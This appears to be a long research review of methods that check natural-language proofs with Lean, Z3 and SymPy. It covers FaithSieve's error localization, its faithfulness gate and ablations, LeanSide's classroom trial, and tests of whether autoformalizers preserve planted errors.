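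Suppose the premises are *A*, "*A* implies *B*" and "*B* implies *C*", and a model has to derive *C*. Its first step derives *B* from *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Z3 looks for a case in which both premises are true and *B* is false, and finds none, so the step is correct. The second step derives *C* from *B* and "*A* implies *B*". Z3 finds a case in which both are true and *C* is false, so the step is wrong. *C* does follow from the original premises, but the model cited "*A* implies *B*" instead of "*B* implies *C*". In LeanPRM, an early error makes every later step incorrect, but Z3 checks each step separately, so later steps can still be correct.

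Although the training data is formal, the verifiers improved at judging prose. On ProcessBench, AUROC rose from 75.9 to 85.8 for a model based on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 67.4 to 77.3 for one based on Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC is the chance, as a percentage, that the verifier rates a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one. When the verifiers had to choose the best of seven solutions, the gains were again much smaller, averaging 1.4 and 1.7 points on four mathematics benchmarks.

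FoVer's gain on ProcessBench doesn't contradict LeanPRM's failure to improve there, because the two results use different metrics. FoVer's metric, AUROC, depends only on how a verifier ranks the steps, so it wouldn't change if a model became uniformly stricter. Extra strictness directly lowers LeanPRM's score, which depends on identifying exactly the right step. Kamoi and colleagues saw signs of such strictness. One of their verifiers lowered its score for a step from 1.00 to 0.68 because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which did not affect the answer.

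FoVer also provides some indirect evidence on the control that LeanPRM lacks. FoVer's verifiers never saw a prose proof in training, so familiarity with the style of such proofs can't explain their improvement. This makes it more plausible that verifiers learn something general about checking an argument from exact labels. But the ProcessBench comparison was with untrained models, which had no practice at labelling steps, and labels from a model judge might have provided that practice just as well.

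## FaithSieve: using Lean evidence while judging a proof

LeanPRM's labels were least reliable where Lean had rejected a step, because many sound steps failed for purely formal reasons. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs Lean on selected parts of a proof while a language model judges the proof. Unlike LeanPRM, it treats Lean's failure to prove a claim as inconclusive, and it counts a claim as refuted only when a program shows it to be false. It returns either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step.

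Earlier systems also used Lean to check reasoning written in prose. *Safe* (Liu, 2025) translated each step of a model's reasoning into Lean and tried to prove it. *HERMES* (2025) added a check on the translation, in which a model turns the Lean statement back into prose and compares it with the original step. FaithSieve does more to control which claim is given to Lean, because a valid Lean proof of the wrong claim can mislead the judge.

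### Two ways a valid Lean proof can mislead

Suppose a proof starts from "*n* is divisible by 6" (*a*), infers "*n* is divisible by 12" (*b*), and from that infers "*n* is even" (*c*). The step from *a* to *b* is wrong, because 6 is not divisible by 12, but *c* does follow from *a*. If the system uses Lean to prove *c* from *a*, Lean will accept a proof that never mentions 12, and the faulty step will appear to have passed. Wang and colleagues call this a locality mismatch. Better proof search makes it worse, because a stronger prover is more likely to find a proof that bypasses the faulty step. To catch the error, the system has to check the step from *a* to *b* separately.

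A semantic mismatch occurs when the Lean statement differs in meaning from the original claim. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook theorem that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A model's Lean translation looked right, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean statement but does not contain the identity, so Lean could refute the statement even though the textbook theorem is true. A mismatch can also make the translation of a false claim provable, for instance by weakening the conclusion.

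Repairing a statement until it compiles can make its meaning drift further. When Zhang and colleagues gave a GPT-5.2 agent access to Lean's error messages, the share of its 227 translations that compiled rose by 49 percentage points on average, but translations that failed a check of their meaning made up 22 of those points. FaithSieve also uses compiler messages to repair its statements, so it needs a separate check of what they mean.

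### From a proof to claims that Lean can check

FaithSieve first has a model split each numbered step into smaller ones, ideally with one inference each. The prompt forbids the model to correct anything, because a silently repaired proof would have no error left to find. (Models that translate flawed proofs into Lean can make the same unwanted repairs.)

The model builds a tree of proof states from the smaller steps. Each state lists the current goal and everything the proof has assumed or derived so far, and each edge is one inference. In one published example, the proof starts by splitting into two cases. One branch assumes that *m* is odd, with the goal of showing that (*n*, *m*) = (1, 1), and the other assumes that *m* is even, with the goal of showing that (*n*, *m*) = (3, 2). Later steps in a branch inherit its assumption, so the tree records exactly what each inference may use.

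An olympiad proof produces about 16 of these local units on average, and checking them all in Lean would take a lot of computation. A model therefore gives each unit a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system focuses on the earliest unit that scores above 0.6 and also looks at up to six units before it, in case the error began earlier. On the olympiad proofs, the search selected 1,720 of 5,458 units as candidates for checking.

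Some errors are lost before Lean runs. Human experts checked 50 of the decompositions and found that 43 preserved the proof's first error. In another sample, the selected units covered the first error in 23 of the 25 flawed proofs.

The system turns each selected unit into one or more obligations, which are explicit claims that must hold if the inference is sound. The type of inference determines the obligation. A derived fact must follow from what came before, and the cases in a case split must cover every possibility. In the example above, the obligation for the faulty step would be "if 6 divides *n*, then 12 divides *n*". When a step introduces a new fact and also uses it to simplify the goal, the system writes two obligations, so that the proof can't rely on the new fact before it has been checked.

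### The faithfulness gate

A model then writes a Lean statement for each obligation, and a semantic checker, also a language model, scores how well the two match. The checker lists the obligation's assumptions and the parts of its conclusion and gives each a score from 0 (missing or contradicted) to 1 (exactly preserved). Let *P* be the average score of the assumptions and *C* the average score of the parts of the conclusion. A third score, *H*, averages five broader ratings. They cover whether the Lean statement expresses the same inference, uses the same objects, keeps the direction of the implication, keeps assumptions and conclusions in their roles, and makes a direct mathematical claim instead of an empty one. The faithfulness score is

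*S* = √(*P* × *C*) × *H*.

If an obligation has five assumptions and the translation loses one, *P* is 0.8. With every other score perfect, *S* is about 0.89. A statement passes the gate if *S* reaches a threshold and the scores for direction, roles and conclusion are also high enough. Wang and colleagues do not give the threshold for *S*. If a statement fails, the model revises it using the checker's report. If no version passes within the budget, the obligation is inconclusive.

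The formula handles added assumptions poorly, which is a problem because adding one is an easy way to make a doubtful claim provable. *P* is an average over the assumptions in the original, so an assumption that appears only in the Lean statement has no score of its own. It affects the result only if the checker detects it when giving the broader ratings or listing signs of drift.

*Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a system for formalizing whole documents, uses a stricter rule. It also compares the two versions part by part, but the worst comparison sets the grade, so a single missing or added assumption sends the statement back for repair. In one case, Fyan rejected a Lean statement for assuming that a space had finite dimension. The source textbook assumes this throughout, but the exercise did not mention it.

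### Proving or refuting a claim

Once a statement passes the gate, the suspicion score determines what the system tries to prove. If the claim is probably right, a proof-writing agent tries to prove it. If the claim is probably wrong, the agent tries to prove its negation or find a counterexample. If the agent doesn't succeed within ten minutes, the result is inconclusive. Simple numerical claims such as 3 + 4 = 7 go to SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, instead of Lean.

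One of the published refutations concerns a proof that had derived 12*a* − 2*b* = 20 and 9*a* + *b* = 14 and concluded that *a* = 4/3. A shortened version of the Lean theorem is:

```lean
theorem not_four_thirds (a b : ℝ)
    (h1 : 12 * a - 2 * b = 20) (h2 : 9 * a + b = 14) :
    a ≠ 4 / 3 := by
  intro h
  linarith
```

Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30*a* = 48, so *a* is 8/5. The commentary in *FaithSieve* mistakenly gives 30*a* = 24 and *a* = 4/5. This error does not affect the refutation, because Lean checked only that *a* cannot be 4/3.

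This kind of refutation is sound only if the assumptions are consistent. Lean can prove anything from contradictory assumptions, including the negation of a correct step. Correct steps in a proof by contradiction could therefore be wrongly refuted, since the assumptions there are contradictory on purpose. A concrete counterexample avoids the problem because it has to satisfy all the assumptions.

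Finally, the system matches the results to the original numbered steps and reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. A refuted obligation counts as reliable evidence, as does agreement between the formal diagnostics and a model's own review of the step. If there is no such evidence, a model assesses all the available information and either accepts the proof or flags a step as risky, so the verdict can still depend entirely on a model's judgment.

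### First-error accuracy

Wang and colleagues built two test sets. ProofLoc-Olympiad has 350 algebra and number theory problems, and ProofLoc-University has 200 problems from textbooks in six subjects, including topology, linear algebra and real analysis. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write one proof for each problem. They asked for a complete proof and did not ask for mistakes, so the errors are the model's own. PhD students in mathematics marked the first step that invalidated each proof and settled disagreements by discussion.

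The baseline is a direct judge, in which the same model reads the problem and proof and gives its verdict in one pass. For first-error accuracy, a verdict must give the exact step containing the first error, or "correct" for a correct proof. Pass/fail accuracy only requires telling correct proofs from flawed ones.

| Test set and model | First-error: direct | First-error: FaithSieve | Pass/fail: direct | Pass/fail: FaithSieve |
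|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, GPT-5.4 | 72.29% | 81.43% | 88.29% | 93.71% |
| University, GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 84.5% | 87.0% | 92.5% |
| Olympiad, Qwen3.5-9B | 53.71% | 74.00% | 76.00% | 89.14% |
| University, Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |

With GPT-5.4, first-error accuracy rose by a little over nine points on both sets. On the university set, FaithSieve was right where the direct judge was wrong on 30 proofs, and the reverse happened on 11, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gains varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 87.5% to 100% in linear algebra but stayed at 80% in convex optimization. Wang and colleagues suggest that algebra suits the method because its proofs break into clear local derivations. With only 20 to 50 proofs per subject, these differences are uncertain.

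### Removing parts of the system

To see which parts matter, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time on the olympiad set. They reused the outputs of earlier stages where possible, so that differences would come from the missing part and not from a fresh run. First-error accuracy was as follows:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Tree of proof states only | 75.7% | 65.7% |
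| Local units, no Lean or SymPy | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| No faithfulness gate | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| No local units | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Direct judge | 72.3% | 53.7% |

The largest drop comes from removing the local units and collecting evidence about the original, coarser steps. GPT-5.4 loses more than 20 points and ends up 11 points below the direct judge. A locality mismatch would explain this, since Lean can prove a coarse step's conclusion without testing the inferences inside the step. But the later stages were designed for small units, so part of the drop may come from their handling coarse steps badly. With Qwen3.5-9B, the version without local units still beats the direct judge by almost nine points.

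Without the faithfulness gate, GPT-5.4 falls by 10.6 points, to slightly below the version with no formal checks. Unfiltered Lean evidence therefore seems not to have helped, and may have hurt. Qwen3.5-9B falls by only about three points.

The table also suggests how much the formal checks contributed. For GPT-5.4, they added eight points to a version that already divided the proof into local units and had a model review each one. For Qwen3.5-9B, they added about three points, and most of its 20-point gain over direct judging came from breaking the proof into smaller pieces. A weaker model may need more help finding where to look. It also has to write the Lean statements and proofs itself, and may have done so less well.

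None of these versions removes Lean but keeps SymPy, so the results do not show how much of the gain is due to Lean. A simple calculator could catch some of the arithmetic slips in GPT-4o's proofs.

### Errors in each direction

Wang and colleagues published full counts of GPT-5.4's errors. The last column of this table counts flawed proofs that the system rejected while naming the wrong step. For the direct judge, these counts follow from the published accuracies.

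| Test set | Method | False rejections | False acceptances | Wrong step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Direct judge | 33 of 153 (21.6%) | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 56 |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 43 |
| University | Direct judge | 22 of 130 (16.9%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 24 |
| University | FaithSieve | 9 of 130 (6.9%) | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 16 |

On the olympiad set, FaithSieve got 32 more proofs exactly right than the direct judge. The main benefit was fewer false rejections, which account for 19 of these, and the other 13 come from naming the right step more often. The number of false acceptances did not change on the olympiad set and rose from four to six on the university set, which is too small a rise to mean much. There is no sign here that the formal checker helped catch errors that a model overlooks, though one might have expected it to be most useful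 for that.

Part of the reason is that GPT-5.4 already detected about 95% of the flawed proofs by itself, probably because GPT-4o's mistakes are fairly easy for a newer model to see. Harder proofs leave more room for improvement. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had GPT-5.4 judge 21 research-level proofs three times. On average it accepted 2.33 of the 10 flawed proofs and rejected 2.67 of the 11 valid ones, often because of conventions that specialists leave unstated. But Mathlib is most likely to lack the necessary definitions in research-level mathematics, so Lean might settle fewer claims there.

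Checking a proof in smaller pieces can reduce false alarms without Lean. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, rewrote proofs as self-contained modules in ordinary language and had a model check each one. On Hard2Verify, with eight runs combined, their method found about as many of the wrong steps as a direct judge and flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. Sun's own method, also without Lean, made a model write out a full justification for every step. It accepted none of the ten flawed proofs but rejected three of the valid ones.

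The Lean and SymPy checks probably contributed to FaithSieve's drop in false rejections, since splitting the proof into smaller pieces does not seem to explain it alone. With GPT-5.4 on the olympiad set, pass/fail accuracy was 88.3% for the direct judge, 88.6% with only the tree, 88.0% with local units but no formal checks, and 93.7% with the full system.

How they contributed is less clear. FaithSieve tries to prove a claim in Lean only when the claim already looks probably right. If a step looks wrong, it tries to refute the step instead, so a correct step that the model doubted would not get a proof. The refutation should fail, and the result is then inconclusive. The model making the final decision may have treated the failed refutation as a reason to accept the step, which would be reasonable, although a failed refutation is much weaker evidence than a proof.

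Wang and colleagues do not report how many obligations Lean proved, refuted or left inconclusive, so readers cannot tell how much the formal checks covered or which explanation accounts for most of the improvement. They could settle the question by tracing the evidence for the olympiad proofs that the direct judge wrongly rejected and FaithSieve accepted.

### The audit of the gate

Two human experts independently compared each of 135 Lean statements from past runs with the obligation it was supposed to express. They did not see the gate's decisions, and they resolved their disagreements afterward.

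| Experts' judgment | Gate accepted | Gate rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 105 | 10 | 115 |
| Unfaithful | 13 | 7 | 20 |

The gate accepted 91% of the faithful statements, but it also accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. With so few unfaithful statements in the sample, the true share that it lets through could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The gate raised the share of faithful statements slightly, from 85% (115 of 135) to 89% of those it accepted (105 of 118). Wang and colleagues say that the gate "substantially agrees with human judgments", though they add that it cannot guarantee faithfulness. It agrees with the human judgments on 112 of the 135 statements, but a gate that accepted everything would have agreed on 115. Its balanced accuracy is 63%, where 50% is chance.

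Of the 13 unfaithful statements that passed, five had added or strengthened assumptions, six were vacuous or trivial, and five had a weakened claim (some had more than one fault). These faults all tend to make a statement easier to prove, so a "passed" result from FaithSieve deserves some suspicion even after the gate, especially if the original step was doubtful.

This audit is hard to reconcile with the fall of 10.6 points, or 37 proofs, when the gate was removed. In the audit, the gate stopped 7 unfaithful statements out of 135. At that rate, if each of the 1,720 selected units had produced one Lean statement, the gate would have stopped about 89 unfaithful statements, and around two in five of them would have had to change a verdict to account for the fall. That is possible but seems high. The experiment also loosened a threshold on translation confidence, so it may have removed more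 than the audit measured. The gate may also catch many problems earlier, by sending poor statements back for revision, and the audit would miss that if it covered only the revised versions.

Other gates have performed better, though on different statements. Zhang and colleagues accept a statement only if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro score its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. This rule accepted 131 of 198 compiled statements from their own agent. Human reviewers found that 67 of 70 sampled acceptances were faithful, as were 13 of the 67 rejected statements. By these figures, about 70% of the compiled statements were faithful, compared with about 96% of the accepted ones. The rule rejected about 9% of the faithful statements, as FaithSieve's gate did, but accepted only about 9% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 65% for FaithSieve. Some of this difference may be due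 to the material, since errors in translating a whole textbook theorem may be easier to spot than errors in one step of a proof.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Fyan's part-by-part comparison on 300 Lean statements, half of which experts had labelled inconsistent with the original text. Fyan caught 87.3% of the inconsistent statements, and a direct judge using the same model caught 82.0%, but Fyan raised 39 false alarms against the direct judge's 8. When the researchers relabelled the statements by a stricter standard, Fyan caught 77.7% and the direct judge 63.6%, and Fyan's false alarms fell to 10. Fyan was built to apply the stricter standard, which gives it some advantage in the second comparison.

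Zhao and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because each leads only to another round of translation, while nobody may ever notice a mismatch that gets through. The same argument applies to FaithSieve, where a rejected statement at worst leaves an obligation inconclusive. A stricter gate would be worth testing, perhaps with a second model from another company. FaithSieve appears to use one model to write and check the Lean statements, so it could easily make the same misreading in both stages. For this reason, *M2F* (2026), a formalization project that shares an author with FaithSieve, relies on a human expert to confirm its statements.

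The best setting for the gate also depends on how good the translations are. Zhang and colleagues tested two newer translators, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their compiled statements. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed these rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own translations, although GPT-6.1 Sol decided the cases where the two disagreed. When few statements are wrong, most rejections discard good evidence, even if the gate is no worse than before.

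### Cost and the high-budget controls

In a sample of 50 problems, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per problem with GPT-5.4, 137 times as many as the direct judge's 911. With Qwen3.5-9B, it used 152 times as many. This raises the question of whether the direct judge would do as well if it could use as many tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on 200 examples from BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of AI-written reasoning in which the first mistake is marked. They tried taking the most common of 241 direct verdicts, using a model to combine the reports of 96 separate reviewers, and splitting up the proof and having models argue for and against the suspicious steps.

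| Method | First-error accuracy | Pass/fail accuracy | Tokens, relative to FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithSieve | 61.0% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 241 direct verdicts | 51.0% | 53.0% | 100% |
| Panel of 96 reviewers | 52.0% | 56.0% | 124% |
| Splitting, attack and defence | 55.5% | 57.0% | 83% |

Voting did not help because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. On 90 of the 200 examples, it gave the same answer all 241 times. The other two methods did a little better, but neither came close to FaithSieve.

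These controls show that not every use of extra tokens would have produced the same gain. They are less informative about mathematical proofs, because the 200 examples involve multi-step arithmetic, tracking objects as people swap them, and matching brackets. An exact calculator is especially useful for the arithmetic, which makes up 80 of the examples. Wang and colleagues also switched off the model's extended reasoning, which would have been an obvious way to use a larger token budget.

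The evidence on proofs is thinner. On the university set, GPT-5.4 reached 76.0% first-error accuracy both with five votes and with two critics followed by an adjudicator. FaithSieve scored 8.5 points higher than each (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 14.5), but neither alternative was matched to its budget. In the single-pass baseline on that set, the prompt told GPT-5.4 to give only the verdict and limited its output to 64 tokens, so it had almost no room to work through the proof. A fairer comparison would let GPT-5.4 reason about each proof at length, using roughly as many tokens as FaithSieve. Until someone runs that comparison, we can't rule out that some of FaithSieve's gain comes from thinking for longer.

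## Flawed proofs translated into Lean: a classroom trial and a controlled test

Lean can catch an error in a proof only if the translation preserves it, so FaithSieve's prompts forbid the model to correct anything. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a short example of a translation that removed an error. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. Their informal proof factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asserts that both factors are non-negative. Both claims are wrong, since the factorization gives −1 at *x* = 0, where *p*(0) is 1, and *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. They gave this proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

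Using Lean's result to label the original proof, or to test a verifier that checked it, treats a flawed proof as correct.

### LeanSide in a linear algebra course

For *LeanSide* (2026), Guo, Kothari and colleagues built a system that lets students write proofs in ordinary language and get feedback based on Lean. They used it for 13 weeks in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course. A language model first splits the student's proof into minimal claims and resolves ambiguous wording. The next stage writes a Lean statement for each claim, with `sorry` where the proof would go, and a prover tries to replace each `sorry` with a real proof. If Lean accepts every claim, a further stage checks whether the claims together prove the theorem. Finally, a model translates the Lean statements back into English without seeing what the student wrote, so the student can check whether the system interpreted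 the proof correctly.

The study covers 23 students, none of whom could write Lean proofs at the level of the course. In two-hour sessions they submitted 137 proofs, counting revisions. Of these, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained at least one wrong step, and 24 were correct but incomplete. Two researchers who knew the course reviewed the steps and their translations, and the instructor settled disagreements. They judged steps by the marking rubric, so a mathematically valid step could count as incorrect if it had the wrong level of detail.

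| Experts' judgment of the step | Total | Unfaithful translation | Faithful, right verdict | Faithful, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) | 980 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (19%) | 94 | 1 |

The translator turned nearly one in five incorrect steps into a different claim in Lean, about eleven times the rate for correct steps. A test on all the steps together would obscure this difference, because only a tenth of them are incorrect. It would put the translator's error rate at about 3.5%, and a test on correct steps alone would put it below 2%.

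### How the compiler loop repairs errors

Twelve of the unfaithful translations had the same cause. Suppose a student means to write that *A*ᵀ*A* is symmetric, where *A* has three rows and two columns, but leaves out the transpose. A faithful translation would be:

```lean
example (A : Matrix (Fin 3) (Fin 2) ℝ) :
    (A * A).IsSymm := by sorry
```

Lean rejects this before anyone tries to prove it, because the dimensions of a matrix are part of its type and a 3 × 2 matrix can't be multiplied by another 3 × 2 matrix. LeanSide's translator then receives the error message and tries again until the statement compiles. The obvious fix is to put the transpose back, which turns the student's mistake into a true statement.

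The prompt required the translator to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. But the loop could succeed only with a statement that compiled, so a faithful translation of this kind of error could never pass. A false equation such as 2 + 2 = 5 does not have this problem, because it compiles as a Lean statement and can then be refuted.

One remedy would be to treat a persistent type error as possible evidence that the student's step is wrong. LeanSide reported some type errors, and one student got feedback that "a matrix and a single number cannot be equal". But correct steps can also fail to compile, which is a problem for LeanPRM's labels too.

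Bastounis and colleagues describe a more general version of the loop, in which a model revises a whole Lean proof until it compiles. A faithful translation of an invalid proof should never compile, so the loop can end only when the model gives up or departs from the original. The compiler also doesn't detect content lost in translation. *Sage* (2026), which describes a translation system that adds a check of meaning to the loop, gives an example in which the translation drops a minimality condition and the resulting weaker statement still compiles.

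The other main cause in LeanSide was vague writing. When a student's step was ambiguous or barely a claim, the translator sometimes wrote a stronger statement than the student intended.

### How small errors add up over a proof

LeanSide wrongly rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that were faithfully translated, or 4%. Some were rejected because the prover was a fast, fairly weak model with a library of lemmas for the expected solutions, so it struggled with unusual approaches and with true statements that didn't advance the proof. Others were rejected because students left conventions unstated. For example, a student might write *P* = *U*Σ*V* without giving the dimensions, and the translator might then treat *U*, Σ and *V* as ordinary numbers.

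Whole proofs fared much worse. Of the 56 fully correct proofs, LeanSide marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27%. A proof had about 8.5 steps on average. If each correct step has a 3.9% chance of rejection and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one step fails is

1 − (1 − 0.039)^8.5 ≈ 0.29.

The share actually marked as containing an error was lower, at 20%. With only 56 proofs, the difference could be chance, but false rejections may also cluster in the unfinished and incorrect proofs, where students listed more facts that didn't advance the proof. For a proof of 50 steps, the same calculation gives an 86% chance of at least one false rejection, so an error rate per step that sounds low can make an anchor nearly useless for judging long proofs.

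LeanSide accepted only one of the 95 wrong steps that had faithful translations. It had misclassified that step as a repetition of something already known, and it does not send such steps to Lean. This false acceptance rate leaves out the 22 wrong steps with unfaithful translations. If Lean accepted all 22, the rate would be 23 of 117, or 20%. Guo and colleagues report very few false acceptances of whole proofs, which suggests that Lean rejected some of the mistranslated claims or that many of the proofs had another fault that Lean detected.

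Students had good reason to trust an accepted step. Even under the worst assumption, at least 97% of accepted steps were correct, though this is partly because 90% of all steps were correct. Rejections were less reliable. Among the faithful translations, 94 of the 134 steps LeanSide rejected were wrong.

### How well students noticed bad translations

Guo and colleagues asked students whether each back-translated claim matched what they had meant, and compared the answers with the experts' judgments. Students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations and 87% of the faithful ones. FaithSieve's gate did worse on unfaithful statements, stopping 7 of 20, but the students had the advantage of knowing what they had meant.

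If those percentages applied to every step, students would have objected to about 33 of the 40 unfaithful translations and about 145 of the 1,115 faithful ones, so most of their objections would have been mistaken. A faithful translation often looks quite different from the original sentence, and recognising that the two are equivalent takes some mathematical skill.

The interface also led students to look first at steps with error messages and pay less attention to steps marked green. In three cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because Lean had proved the altered claim and the step had turned green. LeanSide made students confirm every translation before they submitted their final work, but by then an earlier mistranslation might already have caused misleading errors in later steps.

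In 11 revisions, however, the repair helped students find their own mistake, because they noticed that the verified claim differed from what they had written. This works only when a person compares the two versions. An automated pipeline that records only the verdict would mark the wrong step as correct after the same repair.

Even a claim translated faithfully into Lean can pass for the wrong reason. One student learned from comments in the Lean code that a verified step was true only because both sides reduced to 0 = 0. Another found that the prover had used the theorem's conclusion to prove one of the steps leading up to it.

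### Seven translators and 2,637 small edits

LeanSide's errors were real, but there were only 117, all from one course. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) ran a larger test with planted changes. They asked models to translate informal theorems and their proofs into Lean. The problems came from miniF2F, which collects competition and textbook problems, and MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems.

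Four of the seven models are specialised theorem provers that the researchers repurposed as translators: DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and two sizes of Kimina-Prover. The fifth is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model. The other two, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, were built to translate proofs.

In the first experiment, two language models paraphrased each theorem and proof without changing the mathematics. An output counted as fully correct if it compiled and a judge model rated both the statement and the proof as matching the original. Scores were low and varied with the wording. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 1.2% on the original text and 12.7% on one paraphrase. ProofBridge beat Gemini by 4.1 points on the originals but trailed it on all four paraphrased versions.

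Much of this variation, however, is randomness in the models' output. Gui and colleagues sampled ProofBridge several times on the same miniF2F problems. Two outputs differed in full correctness 18.4% of the time when they came from the same text and 20.1% when they came from different wordings. Changing the wording has a small effect, but a single output per proof is unreliable whatever the wording.

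The second experiment directly tests whether translation into Lean preserves errors. Gui and colleagues made 2,637 local edits, each changing one number, reversing one symbol (such as ≤ to ≥), or deleting the reasoning for one step while keeping its conclusion. For example, a proof might go from 2*x* + 3 = 17 to 2*x* = 14 and then *x* = 7. If an edit changes 14 to 16, a faithful translation must contain the false step 2*x* = 16.

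To detect reversion, a judge model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) looked for the part of the Lean code that corresponded to the edit. It labelled the output faithful if it found the new value there, reverted if it found the old one, and unclear if it found neither. The judge had to quote the code supporting its label, and a program checked that the quotation was genuine. One of the researchers reviewed 150 labels by hand and questioned only two.

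Adding up the published counts for number and symbol edits inside proofs gives the following results for each model's 1,274 outputs:

| Model | Kept the edit | Restored the original | Unclear | Kept, as share of identifiable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover 1.7B | 10 | 154 | 1,110 | 6% |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 15 | 342 | 917 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 43 | 530 | 701 | 8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 43 | 535 | 696 | 7% |
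| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 292 | 965 | 6% |
| ProofBridge | 254 | 359 | 661 | 41% |
| ProofFlow | 254 | 748 | 272 | 25% |

Gui and colleagues base their main results on identifiable outputs, those that clearly kept the edit or restored the original. Among these outputs, the two purpose-built systems were much more faithful than the rest but still restored the original more than half the time. In one proof, the edited text read "Rewrite 4 as 5²", and ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2² in Lean.

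That measure gives too little weight to the unclear outputs. In many of them, the model closed the proof with a single automated command such as `norm_num`, which does arithmetic, without writing out the edited step. These outputs are not reversions, but they also leave the planted error out of what Lean checks. When all outputs are counted, ProofBridge and ProofFlow each kept the edit in 20% of them, and no other model kept it in more than 4%.

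The models also often replaced deleted reasoning, supplying a new justification in 57% to 86% of identifiable cases on miniF2F. I would not count all of these as failures of the same kind, because translating into Lean requires filling in details that the informal proof omits, and which additions are acceptable is a matter of convention. The smallest Kimina model appeared best at keeping the gaps, but about two-thirds of its "faithful" outputs had an empty proof.

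Models followed edits to the theorem's statement more often than edits to the proof. On miniF2F, ProofBridge kept about 80% of the statement edits, though Gemini kept only 23%, perhaps because it remembered or re-derived the original problem. (Errors in formal statements are a separate problem, which *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) documents.)

These rates probably overstate how often translators would repair natural errors. A single altered number contradicts the lines around it and looks like a typing mistake, but someone who believes that 2*x* = 16 will go on to conclude that *x* = 8. The models were also asked for Lean that compiles and were not told to preserve errors.

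### When Lean's acceptance says nothing about the proof

If translation preserved errors, Lean should accept fewer outputs after an edit to the proof. This table uses Gui and colleagues' results to compare the share of outputs that compiled for the original problems with the share that compiled after a change to one number in the proof. Nearly every problem had such an edit, so the two groups are comparable.

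| Model | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, edited | miniF2F, original | miniF2F, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover 1.7B | 39.8% | 35.6% | 38.5% | 42.7% |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 49.2% | 45.0% | 44.7% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 25.8% | 25.8% | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 16.8% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 57.9% | 46.3% | 48.5% |
| ProofBridge | 33.2% | 33.9% | 37.3% | 36.1% |
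| ProofFlow | 27.4% | 19.6% | 26.6% | 17.4% |

For Gemini and ProofBridge, the edits made almost no difference to whether Lean accepted the result. Only ProofFlow's acceptance rate fell clearly on both sets, and Lean still accepted about two-thirds as many edited proofs as originals. Acceptance would not fall to zero even with perfect translation, because some edits leave a proof valid and a compiled file can still contain `sorry`, but it should fall much further than this.

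Suppose a translator finds its own proof of 58% of true theorems, whatever informal proof it receives. If it receives 100 correct proofs and 100 flawed proofs, all of true theorems, Lean accepts 58 of each. A perfect verifier would agree with Lean on 58 of the correct proofs and 42 of the flawed ones, or 50% of the 200. A verifier that passed everything would agree on 116, or 58%, and so would score higher than the perfect one.

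A verifier trained on such labels would learn to predict which theorems the translator can prove. The labels are more useful when a flawed proof leads to a false conclusion, such as a wrong numerical answer, because Lean rejects every attempted proof of a false theorem.

Translations of correct proofs can also differ from the originals. For the unedited MATH-500 problems, 58.0% of Gemini's outputs compiled, but according to the judge, fewer than half of those (26.4% of all outputs) matched both the statement and the proof.

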